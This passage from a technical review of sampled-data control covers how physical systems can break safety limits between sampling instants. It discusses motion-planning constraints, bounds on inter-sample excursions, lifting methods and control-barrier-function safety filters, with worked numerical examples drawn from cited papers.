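The inflated circle covers more than two and a half times the area of the real one, so the planner may reject safe routes or find no route at all. Shorter steps reduce the inflated radius, to 2.36 metres with steps of 0.25 seconds and 2.06 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. But steps of 0.1 seconds require five times as many waypoints as the original plan, each with its own choice of how to pass the obstacle, which makes the problem harder to solve.

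The planner can also add checks only where they are needed. *Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* separates the times when the planner checks for obstacles from the steps of the motion model. Its iterative method solves the problem, adds checking times and solves it again, which avoids a fine grid over the whole trip.

### Constraints on the path between waypoints

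Richards and Turnbull, and Dueri and colleagues, developed constraints that prevent collisions between waypoints. In *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning*, Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira (2025) explain the usual constraint for convex obstacles with straight edges. If any edge of such an obstacle is extended into a line, the whole obstacle lies on one side of it. A waypoint is outside the obstacle if it lies on the other side of at least one of these lines. The usual constraint requires two consecutive waypoints to be on the outer side of the same line. The straight path between them then stays on that side, so it can't touch the obstacle.

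This rules out some safe paths around corners. For example, if a large rectangular obstacle has its lower-left corner at (0, 0), a path from (−1.5, 1) to (1, −1.5) passes safely below and to the left of that corner. But the first waypoint is only to the left of the obstacle and the second is only below it, so the constraint forbids the move. The vehicle has to go through an intermediate waypoint that is both to the left and below, which takes an extra step.

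Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira require only that some point on the path lie on the outer side of both lines. This point divides the path into two pieces, and each piece stays on the outer side of one line, so neither can touch the obstacle. In the example, (−0.25, −0.25) is such a point, so their planner would allow the move. A path from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) has no such point, and it cuts through the obstacle. An earlier version of this idea tested a fixed set of points along the path, whereas theirs lets the optimizer search for a suitable point. In simulated pick-up and delivery missions, their paths took less time and control effort than those of two existing methods, with a modest increase in computing time.

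Both constraints assume that the vehicle travels in a straight line from one waypoint to the next. This is true in Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira's model, where a vehicle with two independently driven wheels keeps its heading for the whole step. A vehicle that turns or accelerates sideways during the step follows a curve, which can touch an obstacle that the straight line misses.

### Charging the planner for violations between waypoints

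Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, give a method that also works for curved paths and nonlinear plants. They add a variable y that accumulates any violation along the path. It follows the equation

dy/dt = max(0, −h(x(t)))².

The right-hand side is zero when the state is safe and positive otherwise, so y never decreases. Because the state and h vary continuously, any violation lasts for some time and increases y. Therefore y stays constant over an interval only if the state is safe throughout, and requiring that y has not increased by the end of each interval replaces infinitely many conditions inside it.

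For the vehicle driving through the round obstacle, let h be its distance from the center minus 2 metres. The accumulated violation is then 0.53 m²·s, although the check at the waypoints found no violation. The planner now has to change the path, which it can do without adding waypoints.

Requiring y to stay exactly constant breaks an assumption of the theory behind the solver. The squared violation has zero slope wherever the path is safe, so at any safe path, two of the solver's constraints respond identically to small changes in the plan. Elango and colleagues therefore let y increase by up to a small tolerance ε in each interval.

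With this tolerance, the solver no longer proves that the path is safe at every moment. A small integral can come from a violation that is deep but brief. Elango and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, the violation at any moment is at most

δ = (4εω)^(1/3),

where ω limits how fast h can change. The limit matters because a violation that grows and shrinks slowly can't be deep without also lasting a long time.

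The cube root makes this bound larger than the tolerance might suggest. If the vehicle travels at up to 10 metres per second, its distance to the obstacle changes no faster than that, so ω = 10. A tolerance of 0.0001 m²·s then still allows the vehicle to enter the obstacle by up to 16 centimetres. To reduce the bound to 1 centimetre, the designer has to cut the tolerance to 0.000000025 m²·s, a factor of 4,000.

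The designer can close the gap by tightening the limit. If the equation for y penalizes the path whenever h falls below δ instead of zero, then an increase of at most ε guarantees that h ≥ 0 throughout the interval. This requires a valid value of ω, which can be hard to find for a complicated plant, and an overestimate makes the margin larger than necessary. For such cases, Elango and colleagues suggest solving the problem, measuring the violation, reducing ε and solving again from the previous solution. The proof also treats the integral as exact, but a computer approximates it by evaluating the path at separate instants, so a full guarantee would have to include the approximation error.

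The method is especially useful when commands are far apart. *Optimization-Based Formation Flight on Libration Point Orbits* (2026) presents a planner for several spacecraft around the Moon that fire their thrusters only twice per orbit. More than four days pass between the two firings on either side of the orbit's farthest point. If the planner enforced a minimum distance only at the firings, the spacecraft could collide between them. It therefore enforces the distance along the whole predicted path by keeping the accumulated violation within a physically negligible tolerance.

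### Policies trained at different step lengths

Learning methods can build the same omission into a policy, the rule that selects a command from the current state. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train neural networks to solve reachability problems, which ask from which states a controller can stay safe whatever disturbances occur within given limits. One network estimates a value V(x, k), the smallest safety margin that the system will have from step k onward if the controller and the disturbance both play their best:

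V(x, k) = min( h(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(next state, k + 1) ).

The minimum covers only the time steps, so this formula does not penalize a command that takes the system through an obstacle on the way to a safe next state.

Feng and colleagues examine how step length affects the result. They train policies at several step lengths for a simulated car moving at constant speed and a two-joint robot arm. They then test the policies in a simulation with much finer steps, where each policy still issues commands at the rate it was trained for. Using a precise numerical solution as the reference, they measure the share of truly safe starting states from which each policy stays safe. This share is close to the best possible at every step length except the longest, 0.5 seconds.

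In a harder test, two cars approach each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle. One must give way early so that both can reach their goals within 8 seconds without a collision. Feng and colleagues test each policy from 20,000 starting states, all safe by construction. The last column of the table shows how much the gap between the cars shrinks in one step if both drive toward each other at the model's top speed of 7 metres per second.

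| Step (s) | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Training time (h) | Closing distance per step (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 82.01 | 17.99 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 99.71 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.075 | 93.49 | 6.51 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 96.31 | 3.69 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 0.125 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1.75 |
| 0.15 | 99.98 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 2.10 |
| 0.3 | 78.75 | 21.25 | 0.6 | 4.20 |

The shortest step, 0.025 seconds, gives one of the worst results, which Feng and colleagues attribute to training error. The method works backward from the final step, so errors in the network pass from each step to the one before, and it needs 320 steps at 0.025 seconds compared with 64 at 0.125 seconds. The method also chooses commands by comparing the values of the states they lead to. These states are almost the same after a very short step, so small errors in the network can reverse the comparison. Feng and colleagues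 attribute the poor result at 0.3 seconds to the length of the step, because the method's local approximation of the dynamics becomes inaccurate over it.

Neither explanation accounts for the dip at 0.075 and 0.1 seconds, so part of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. The table has one figure per step length and no measure of spread. In the main experiment, which used a step of 0.05 seconds, the success rate varied by about 0.2 percentage points across five runs.

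Feng and colleagues also report false positive and false negative rates, but these are not very informative here. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the network had predicted to be safe. At every step length up to 0.15 seconds, the network predicted that every starting state was safe, so this rate is 100 per cent even where only about two runs in 20,000 fail. At 0.3 seconds, the network predicted that every starting state was unsafe, so the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 100 per cent, although the policy succeeded from nearly four-fifths of those states.

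The success rates also don't isolate the effect of violations between steps. Feng and colleagues describe the finer simulation only for the constant-speed car and the robot arm. If the two-car test checked for collisions only at the training steps, it would have been easier to pass with longer steps. The cars must stay 2 metres apart, but at top speed with steps of 0.15 seconds, they could come about 30 centimetres too close between two checks and still pass both. With steps of 0.3 seconds, they could drive through each other without failing a check.

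Feng and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur between steps and offer an optional remedy similar to multirate learning. The policy still issues one command per step, but training simulates the motion within each step more finely and includes the smallest margin found there when comparing commands.

When a robot is already moving away from an obstacle, its smallest margin comes at the start of the step, before the command has had any effect, so every command gets the same score. The original rule would then always select the lower limit of the command, whether or not that was sensible. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues break ties by comparing the values of the states at the end of the step.

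## How far can the state stray between two samples?

Knowing that h ≥ 0 at two successive samples does not bound how far the state can stray between them. A bound also requires some knowledge of how the plant can move, such as how fast h can change, and more detailed knowledge gives a tighter bound.

The first interval of the opening example can serve as a test. For the 10-metre position limit alone, h = 10 − position, and h_k is the value of h at sample k. The first two samples are 1.5 seconds apart, with h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0.25. The true minimum of h between them is −2.2, when the mass is at 12.2 metres.

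### A limit on the rate of change

Suppose that |dh/dt| ≤ L throughout the interval. In the first s seconds, h can fall by at most Ls. In the remaining T − s seconds, it can rise by at most L(T − s), and it has to end at h_{k+1}. Therefore

h(kT + s) ≥ h_k − Ls and h(kT + s) ≥ h_{k+1} − L(T − s).

A number that is at least as large as two others is also at least as large as their average. Averaging the two right-hand sides removes s:

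h(kT + s) ≥ (h_k + h_{k+1} − LT)/2.

For the mass, L can be the speed limit of 10 metres per second. Velocity changes linearly under a constant force, so if it is within its limits at two consecutive samples, it stays within them in between. The bound is (1 + 0.25 − 15)/2 ≈ −6.9, which means the mass can reach at most 16.9 metres. This is valid but far above the true value of 12.2 metres.

To reach the bound, the state must move outward at full speed and then back at full speed, which a mass can't do because its velocity can't reverse instantly. A designer who ignores this and proves all-time safety from the rate alone needs h_k + h_{k+1} ≥ LT. If both samples are equally far inside the limit, that distance must be at least 7.5 metres, so the mass would have to stay within 2.5 metres of the center of a track that extends 10 metres each way.

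### A limit on the curvature

A mass needs time to reverse direction, and a bound on the second derivative accounts for this. Suppose that |d²h/dt²| ≤ M between sampling instants. The bound need not hold at the instants themselves, so the force may jump there.

Let c(s) be the straight line that runs from h_k at s = 0 to h_{k+1} at s = T, and define

g(s) = h(kT + s) − c(s) + M s(T − s)/2.

This function is zero at both ends. Its second derivative is d²h/dt² − M, which is never positive, so the graph of g is a cap that lies on or above the line joining its ends. Hence g(s) ≥ 0, and

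h(kT + s) ≥ c(s) − M s(T − s)/2.

The line c is never below the smaller of the two samples, and s(T − s)/2 is largest at the midpoint, where it equals T²/8. This gives a simpler bound:

h(kT + s) ≥ min(h_k, h_{k+1}) − MT²/8.

In the test interval M is 10, the strongest acceleration available. The simpler bound is 0.25 − 2.81 ≈ −2.56, so the mass can't go beyond 12.56 metres. The line-and-parabola bound gives −2.2 at 0.8 seconds, which equals the true minimum because the controller applies the full push for the whole interval.

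The simpler bound is exact for the alternating force on the double integrator. There the mass is at zero at every sample, and the acceleration has the constant size 2v/T, so

MT²/8 = (2v/T) × T²/8 = vT/4.

This is the actual swing, which is 1 metre when v = 4 and T = 1. The rate bound with L = v allows a loss of up to vT/2, which is 2 metres here.

The proof uses only the upper bound d²h/dt² ≤ M. A mass that accelerates toward the limit for the whole interval comes closest to it at one of the ends, where a sample records it. A dip that the samples miss requires a push back toward safety. The bound therefore still holds if the safety function has corners that point up, as 0.5 − |position| does at zero, but not if it has corners that point down. For example, a vehicle is clear of a rectangular obstacle if it is on the outer side of any one edge, so h is the largest of several distances. As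 the vehicle rounds a corner of the obstacle, h can switch instantly from falling to rising, and the designer has to use the rate bound instead.

At the other extreme, some limits can't be violated between samples if they hold at every sample. For the mass's velocity limit, h = 10 − velocity changes linearly within each interval, so M = 0 and the lowest value of h is always at a sample.

### Why one loss shrinks faster than the other

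The table gives the loss each bound allows below two equal samples, for the mass with L = M = 10.

| Sampling period (s) | Rate bound, LT/2 (m) | Curvature bound, MT²/8 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000125 |

Under the rate bound, h can fall at speed L for half the interval, however short the interval is, so the loss is proportional to T. Under the curvature bound, a shorter interval also limits the speed. If h starts and ends at the same value, it has to stop falling somewhere in between, and in the worst case it does so at the midpoint. Its speed at the start is then at most MT/2, its average speed on the way down is half that, and the descent takes T/2 seconds. Both the speed and the time are proportional to T, so the loss is proportional to T².

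The advantage disappears once T exceeds 4L/M, which is 4 seconds for the mass, because the rate bound is then tighter. The advantage also disappears if M grows as T shrinks, as M does for the alternating force at a fixed speed v.

### When only the equation of motion is known

Both bounds need a number that holds along every path the plant might take during the interval. For a nonlinear plant, dx/dt = f(x, u), an engineer may have only the last sampled state, the held command and a Lipschitz constant ℓ. This constant limits how strongly the motion depends on the state:

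‖f(x, u) − f(y, u)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Let d(s) be the distance between the state s seconds after the sample and the sampled state itself, and let F = ‖f(x(kT), u(kT))‖ be the speed at which the state sets off. At a distance d from its starting point, the state moves at a speed of at most F + ℓd. The distance can't grow faster than that, so

dd/ds ≤ F + ℓd, with d(0) = 0.

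Grönwall's inequality says that d can't overtake the solution of the same equation with an equals sign:

d(s) ≤ (F/ℓ)(e^{ℓs} − 1).

If h changes by at most K per unit of distance, then h stays above h_k − K(F/ℓ)(e^{ℓT} − 1). For the mass, K and ℓ are both 1 and F is √(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8. Over 1.5 seconds, the bound allows the state to move by up to 44.6, which would put the mass at 53.6 metres.

When ℓT is small, the bound is close to FT, the distance covered at the starting speed. The table shows how many times larger than FT the bound becomes as ℓT grows.

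| ℓT | Bound divided by FT |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 10 | 2,200 |

The bound can be very loose, as the spring from the earlier example shows. Its mass swings 1 metre each way once per second. Suppose a sample is taken as the mass passes through the center. With position in metres and velocity in metres per second, ℓ is (2π)² ≈ 39.5, so a sampling period of 0.5 seconds gives ℓT ≈ 19.7. The bound on displacement is then nearly 60,000 kilometres.

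Part of this comes from the choice of units. Dividing the velocity by 2π brings ℓ down to 6.28 and the bound to 22 metres. The rest comes from the Lipschitz constant, which limits the strength of the spring's pull but not its direction, so the bound also covers a force of the same strength that drives the mass away from the center. A pendulum with the same frequency for small swings has the same ℓ and therefore the same bound. At a sampling period of 0.05 seconds, the bound is 37 centimetres and the true displacement is 31, so the method works well when ℓT is small.

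Earlier work used the exponential formula with F replaced by Δ, the highest speed of the state anywhere in the region considered. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that if the speed never exceeds Δ, the state moves at most Δs in s seconds, which is always less than the exponential bound with the same Δ. For the mass, Δ is 14.1, so the bound on movement over 1.5 seconds is 21.2 instead of 49.2. The exponential bound is worth using only if the designer knows the speed at the start but not along the way. The simpler bound holds only while the state remains in the region where Δ applies.

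If a plant has no global Lipschitz constant, there may be no bound on how far the state can stray between samples. Nešić and Postoyan note that the state of a nonlinear plant can become infinite before the next sample. For instance, the solution of dx/dt = x² that starts at x = 2 becomes infinite after half a second. With a sampling period of 1 second, the solution no longer exists at the next sample, so a discrete-time model has no state to predict there.

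### Extending a statistical guarantee from a grid to all times

The same inequality can bound the growth of an error. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses it for a controller that can't measure the whole state. In the paper's test problem, a point moves in a plane like a two-dimensional version of the mass and must avoid round obstacles. Sensors measure only its position, with noise, and an estimator estimates the full state from these readings. The controller can keep the estimated state safe, but keeping the true state safe also requires a bound on the distance between the two.

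They obtain this distance by conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to compute a bound that holds with a chosen probability. They simulate 500 runs in which the true state is known and record the largest estimation error in each run on a grid of times 0.02 seconds apart. They then take the 476th smallest of these 500 values, which is 0.0742. If the next run is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, its error stays within 0.0742 at every grid time with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

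This covers only the grid. To fill the gaps, Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the error ε satisfies ‖dε/dt‖ ≤ ℓ‖ε‖ + w, where w covers disturbances and noise. Grönwall's inequality then bounds the error s seconds after a grid time by

0.0742 e^{ℓs} + (w/ℓ)(e^{ℓs} − 1),

or by 0.0742 + ws if ℓ = 0. The controller treats every state within this radius of the estimate as possible and requires all of them to be safe. The result is a 95 per cent guarantee that the true state is safe at every moment of a 5-second run. The bound starts again from 0.0742 at each grid time, so the exponential only ever has to cover 0.02 seconds.

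The example sets ℓ = 0 and w = 0.0146, which lets the radius grow only to 0.0745 between grid times. These values are too small for the disturbances the example permits. The error in the estimated velocity changes at a rate equal to the disturbance, which can reach 0.1 along each axis. Taking the worst case of every term in the example's equations gives ℓ ≈ 2.24 and w ≈ 0.32, which let the radius grow to about 0.084. The correction is small because the grid times are close together. If they were one second apart, the same starting radius would grow to about 1.9, nearly the radius of the obstacles.

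The theorem also requires the command to satisfy a safety condition at almost every moment. Its guarantee therefore covers the times between those at which the error was calibrated, but a controller that holds its command between updates needs a further argument that the held command still satisfies the condition.

### Keeping the whole interval

For linear plants, engineers can avoid these losses by keeping the path between samples. In *A Retrospective View on Sampled-Data Control Systems*, Yamamoto recalls being puzzled as a student by the textbook approach, which was to insert a fictitious sampler at the plant's output, often without mention, and then study the resulting discrete-time system as if it were equivalent to the original. Years later he had the "almost idiotically straightforward" idea, as he calls it, of keeping the signal in each interval as a whole function.

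This is lifting. It cuts a continuous signal f(t) into pieces of length T and treats each piece as one element of a sequence:

f_k(θ) = f(kT + θ), for 0 ≤ θ < T.

Ordinary sampling keeps only f_k(0). Lifting keeps all of f_k, so the original signal can be put back together exactly.

Let w be a disturbance that acts on the plant at every moment, such as wind, and let z = Cx be the quantity to be limited. If E is the matrix through which the disturbance enters, its contribution to the lifted system is

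x_{k+1} = exp(AT) x_k + ∫₀ᵀ exp(A(T − τ)) E w_k(τ) dτ

z_k(θ) = C exp(Aθ) x_k + ∫₀^θ C exp(A(θ − τ)) E w_k(τ) dτ.

The held command adds a similar term to each line. The first line gives the state at the next sample, and the second gives z at every θ in the interval. Both lines are the same for every interval, so the plant and its digital controller together form an ordinary discrete-time system, except that its inputs and outputs are functions instead of numbers. Bamieh and Pearson, and separately Toivonen, developed this form, while Yamamoto's first version also included the whole path of the state.

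In a design example, Yamamoto compares two controllers for the same unstable plant, one designed from the samples and the other from the lifted model. Both bring the sampled response to zero quickly, but the first leaves large ripples between the samples. These ripples appear as a sharp peak near half the sampling frequency in the first controller's lifted frequency response, but its sampled frequency response makes it look like the better of the two.

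### The largest response to a bounded disturbance

Lifting also preserves peaks, because the largest value of a signal over all time is the largest value in any of its pieces. The maximum error of the continuous system therefore equals that of the lifted one, as Pearson (1995) explains in *Robust Control System Design*. This makes it possible to define a worst case that includes the time between samples.

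The peak-to-peak gain γ is the largest possible peak of z divided by the peak of the disturbance that causes it, for a system that starts at rest. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) defines it for purely continuous systems under the name L∞-induced norm. In a sampled-data system, the peak of z is taken over every moment. If the disturbance never exceeds w_max and |z| must never exceed z_max, the system is safe at all times against every such disturbance exactly when

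γ w_max ≤ z_max.

A gain calculated from the samples alone can be badly wrong. With T = 1, the controller u = −2(p + v) brings an undisturbed mass to position zero at the next sample. If a disturbance of 0.1 metres per second squared reverses direction at every sample, the sampled position never exceeds 5 centimetres, the most that any disturbance of that size can cause. But the speed at the samples grows by 0.2 metres per second at each step, and after 20 seconds the mass swings a metre to each side between samples. The gain measured at the samples is 0.5 metres per metre per second squared, but the true gain is infinite because the swings between samples grow without bound.

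Bamieh, Dahleh and Pearson (1993), in *Minimization of the L-Infinity-Induced Norm for Sampled-Data Systems*, show how to design a digital controller that makes the true gain nearly as small as possible. They lift the system and then approximate the part that describes the motion between samples, which reduces the task to an ordinary discrete-time design problem. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the approximation is refined, and they give explicit bounds on it that hold for any controller, so a designer can choose the accuracy in advance. They also find that the original problem and the discrete-time problem differ in geometry, so an exact conversion may not exist. Pearson turned to digital controllers because the best continuous controller for this objective is hard to build and generally irrational, meaning that no finite set of ordinary differential equations describes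 it.

According to Kim and Hagiwara's *L∞-Induced Norm Analysis of Sampled-Data Systems via Piecewise Constant and Linear Approximations*, there is no known way to calculate γ exactly, even for a given controller. They divide each sampling interval into equal pieces and approximate the signals on each piece by constants or straight lines. Earlier work had established how fast such approximations converge. Kim and Hagiwara add upper and lower bounds that a computer can readily evaluate, and a safety argument needs such bounds. Their example is a stable loop with a sampling period of 0.5 seconds and a gain of about 3.56. The table shows the possible error on either side of the estimate.

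| Pieces per interval | Constants: error | Time (s) | Straight lines: error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.0165 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.0041 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.0010 | 41.7 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 7.4 | 0.00016 | 265.8 |

The estimates hardly differ, but a proof has to use the upper bound. Suppose the disturbance is at most 1 and the output must stay within 3.6. Straight lines on 50 pieces are enough to prove this in under three seconds, but constants fail to prove it even on 500 pieces. If the output may reach 4, constants on 200 pieces are enough and take about half a second.

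The method depends on linearity. In a linear plant, the effects of the starting state and of the disturbance during the interval add up, which is why the second line of the lifted system has two separate terms. Yamamoto and Yamamoto (2023) show in *Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems—A Lifting Framework* that a nonlinear plant does not allow this separation. Their lifted model has to carry the entire path of the state from one interval to the next, and in general it has no closed formula. They suggest approximating it by dividing the interval into short steps and applying a numerical method such as Runge–Kutta. Nešić and Postoyan consider lifting less useful for nonlinear plants because the analysis is harder and the computation prohibitive.

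### Why stability carries over and safety may not

Engineers often use only the sampled model to prove that a controller is stable, meaning that a state that starts near a target stays near it and eventually settles there. Grönwall's inequality shows why this is usually valid.

Put the target at x = 0, and suppose that the plant and the controller both come to rest there. The speed F at the start of an interval is then typically at most some constant c times the distance ‖x_k‖ from the target. Substituting this into the bound gives

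‖x(kT + s)‖ ≤ G‖x_k‖, with G = 1 + (c/ℓ)(e^{ℓT} − 1).

The factor G may be very large, but it is the same in every interval. If the sampled states converge to zero, G times those states does too, and so does the state between samples. For nonlinear plants, *Formulas Relating KL Stability Estimates of Discrete-Time and Sampled-Data Nonlinear Systems* (Nešić, Teel and Sontag, 1999) gives formulas for how the state converges at all times, based on an estimate of how the sampled state converges and a limit on its growth between samples.

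The alternating force is no exception to this, because the sampled velocity never dies away and so the sampled state doesn't converge.

Zaccarian, Teel and Nešić (2001), in *On Finite Gain Lp Stability of Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems*, prove that a sampled-data system has a finite gain from disturbances, including from peak to peak, if the plant is globally Lipschitz and its discrete-time model converges exponentially when undisturbed. A finite gain is enough for stability, but whether the state stays within a safety limit depends on how large the gain is.

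The opening example shows the difference. Its commands come from a controller that brings the mass to rest at 4.5 metres in two steps from any starting state, which is about as stable as a digital controller can be. But the mass starts at 9 metres, moving away from the target at 8 metres per second, and reaches 12.2 metres before turning back, which takes it past the limit at 10 metres.

Because the system is linear, starting with a tenth of that distance and speed produces a tenth of the excursion. From 4.95 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the mass goes no further than 5.27 metres, well inside the limit. If the limit were 5.1 metres, the same motion would violate it, although the samples at 4.95, 5.03 and 4.5 metres would all satisfy it. The stability proof would not change, because it does not depend on where the limit is.

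Suppose the target is strictly inside the safe set, so that every state within some distance R of it is safe. Then every interval that starts within R/G of the target is safe throughout. A stable system that converges to the target eventually stays within R/G of it, so the designer only has to check the finite number of intervals before that.

If the target lies on the boundary, there may be no such point. Suppose a mass with friction, which follows dv/dt = −v + u, has to come to rest at position zero without going beyond it, so h is minus the position. Once per second, the controller chooses the command that makes the next sampled position zero. If the mass starts at zero moving outward at 1 metre per second, its velocity at each later sample is −0.72 times the one before, so the system is stable in continuous time as well, and h is exactly zero at every sample. But the mass goes 21 centimetres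 past the limit in the first second, 11 in the third and 6 in the fifth, and keeps crossing the limit in every second interval, about half as far each time.

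## How can a safety filter protect the whole interval?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the plant and checks every command the controller proposes. If a command meets the filter's safety condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does. An engineer can then design or train the controller for its task without proving that the controller itself is safe.

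The usual condition comes from a control barrier function. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the command enters linearly. The chain rule gives the rate of change of the safety function,

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x) u,

and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the limit, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the plant starts in a safe state and the condition holds at every moment, h never becomes negative. At a given state the condition is linear in u, so finding the closest permitted command is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every sample.

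For the mass on the track, the obvious choice h = 10 − position doesn't work. Its rate of change is minus the velocity, which the command can't alter instantly, so the condition places no restriction on the command. A high-order control barrier function gets around this by building the rate of change into the function itself:

h = 10 − position − velocity,

where the velocity is multiplied by one second. While this h is non-negative, the velocity in metres per second is never larger than the remaining distance in metres, so the mass slows down as it approaches the limit and never crosses it. The rate of change is now dh/dt = −v − u. With α(h) = 2h, the filter's condition is u ≤ 2h − v.

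### A condition met only at the samples

Suppose the filter acts once per second, the mass is at rest at 9 metres, and the controller constantly commands the full outward push of 10 metres per second squared. At the first sample h is 1, so the filter cuts the push to 2. One second later the mass is at 10 metres, moving outward at 2 metres per second, and h is −2. The filter then changes the push to −6. The mass still reaches 10.33 metres before turning back, and it is at 9 metres again at the third sample.

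Both commands met the condition when the filter issued them, and the three measured positions (9, 10 and 9 metres) are within the limit. But the first command stops meeting the condition as soon as the mass moves. The growing velocity lowers the permitted push, while the hold keeps the actual push at 2. After 0.41 seconds, h becomes negative.

For this plant, faster sampling alone would be enough. Solving the motion exactly shows that the same filter keeps h non-negative throughout every interval if the sampling period is at most about 0.38 seconds and the brakes can deliver the braking it commands. Most nonlinear plants don't allow such a calculation, so designers tighten the condition instead.

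### Three ways to compute a margin

Breeden and colleagues still check the condition only at the samples, but they make it stricter:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ν.

They call ν the controller margin, and a larger ν makes the filter intervene more strongly. They also define a physical margin, the largest value of h at which the stricter condition stops allowing h to fall. It measures how much of the safe set the filter may give up.

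Their Lipschitz margin keeps the original condition true for the whole interval. Let c(x, u) = dh/dt + α(h), which has to stay non-negative. The command is constant during the interval, so c changes only because the state moves. If the state moves at a speed of at most Δ, it travels at most ΔT. If c changes by at most ℓ₁ per unit of distance, it falls by at most ℓ₁ΔT, and the margin is

ν = ℓ₁TΔ.

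The constant ℓ₁ is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the parts of c. An earlier margin by Shaw Cortez and colleagues is always larger because it uses the exponential bound on the distance instead of ΔT.

The product ℓ₁TΔ combines the worst sensitivity with the worst speed, even if the two never occur together. The reachable-set margin avoids this by setting ν to the largest fall in c over all permitted commands and all states the plant can reach from x_k within one period. This margin is never larger than the Lipschitz margin with the same α, but it requires computing the reachable set or a region that contains it.

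The second-derivative margin drops the requirement that the original condition hold between samples. It asks only that h itself stay non-negative. Suppose that d²h/dt² ≥ −M during the interval, with M ≥ 0. The bound between two known samples needed a limit on how fast dh/dt can rise, but a filter knows only the start of the interval, so it needs a limit on how fast dh/dt can fall. The condition is

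dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T) h_k + MT/2, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

To prove that this is enough, integrate the limit on the second derivative twice. At τ seconds after the sample,

h(kT + τ) ≥ h_k + τ (dh/dt) − Mτ²/2,

where dh/dt is the value at the sample. Substituting the condition gives

h(kT + τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T) h_k + Mτ(T − τ)/2.

If h_k ≥ 0, both terms on the right are non-negative for every τ from 0 to T, so h ≥ 0 throughout the interval. This includes the next sample, so the same argument applies to the next interval.

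For the mass, d²h/dt² is −u, so M is 10 and the margin is 5T. With a period of one second and γ = 1, the filter in the example would have commanded a push of 1 − 0 − 5 = −4 at the first sample, moving the mass away from the limit at once. The mass can rest no closer to the limit than 5T², which is 5 metres for a period of one second and 5 centimetres for a tenth of a second.

### The unicycle and the spacecraft

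Breeden and colleagues test the margins on two simulated systems with T = 0.1. One is a unicycle, a vehicle that can drive forward at a speed of up to 5 and turn at a rate of up to 0.25, and it must get around an obstacle of radius 10. The other is a spacecraft that must turn an instrument toward a target while keeping it at least 36 degrees away from an object such as the sun. In both, the nominal controller does not account for the safety constraint, so the filter alone must enforce it.

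The table gives the global controller margins, which use one worst case for the whole safe set. The mass column applies the same formulas to h = 10 − position − velocity, with speeds up to 10 metres per second. The first three rows use α(h) = h and the last uses γ = 1.

| Margin at T = 0.1 | Mass | Unicycle | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (earlier work) | 3.6 | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 |
| Lipschitz | 3.4 | 570 | 2.9 |
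| Reachable-set | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Second-derivative | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The unicycle's figure of 10⁵⁰ comes from the exponential. Working back from the first two rows gives a sum of roughly 1,140 for its Lipschitz constants, so the exponent at T = 0.1 is about 114. No vehicle could satisfy such a condition. The Lipschitz margin removes the exponential, but a vehicle with a speed of 5 still cannot meet a margin of 570.

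Breeden and colleagues prove that the second-derivative margin is at most half the Lipschitz margin. They have no such proof for the reachable-set margin, although the second-derivative margin was smaller whenever they compared two global margins or two local ones. A local margin uses the worst case near the current state, so it is smaller than a global one, but the filter has to recompute it at every sample.

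The choice of margin determined whether the systems could complete their tasks. The unicycle turned away from its target under the exponential margin and both versions of the Lipschitz margin. The spacecraft eventually drifted away from its target attitude under the global version of every margin except the second-derivative one.

The physical margins differ even more, especially as the sampling period shrinks. The next table gives the smallest margin possible with any permitted α for the unicycle, in the same units as the obstacle's radius.

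| Unicycle | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Reachable-set | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second-derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

Sampling ten times faster reduces the Lipschitz and reachable-set values by a factor of ten and the second-derivative value by a factor of a hundred. All three controller margins are roughly proportional to T, but the second-derivative condition lets h fall at the rate (γ/T)h. The factor γ/T grows as T shrinks, so the plant may come closer to the boundary before the margin stops it. Dividing a margin proportional to T by γ/T gives a distance proportional to T².

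A steeper α doesn't help the other methods in the same way, because they have to keep c non-negative between samples and c contains α(h). With a steeper α, c changes faster as the state moves, so the margin has to be larger.

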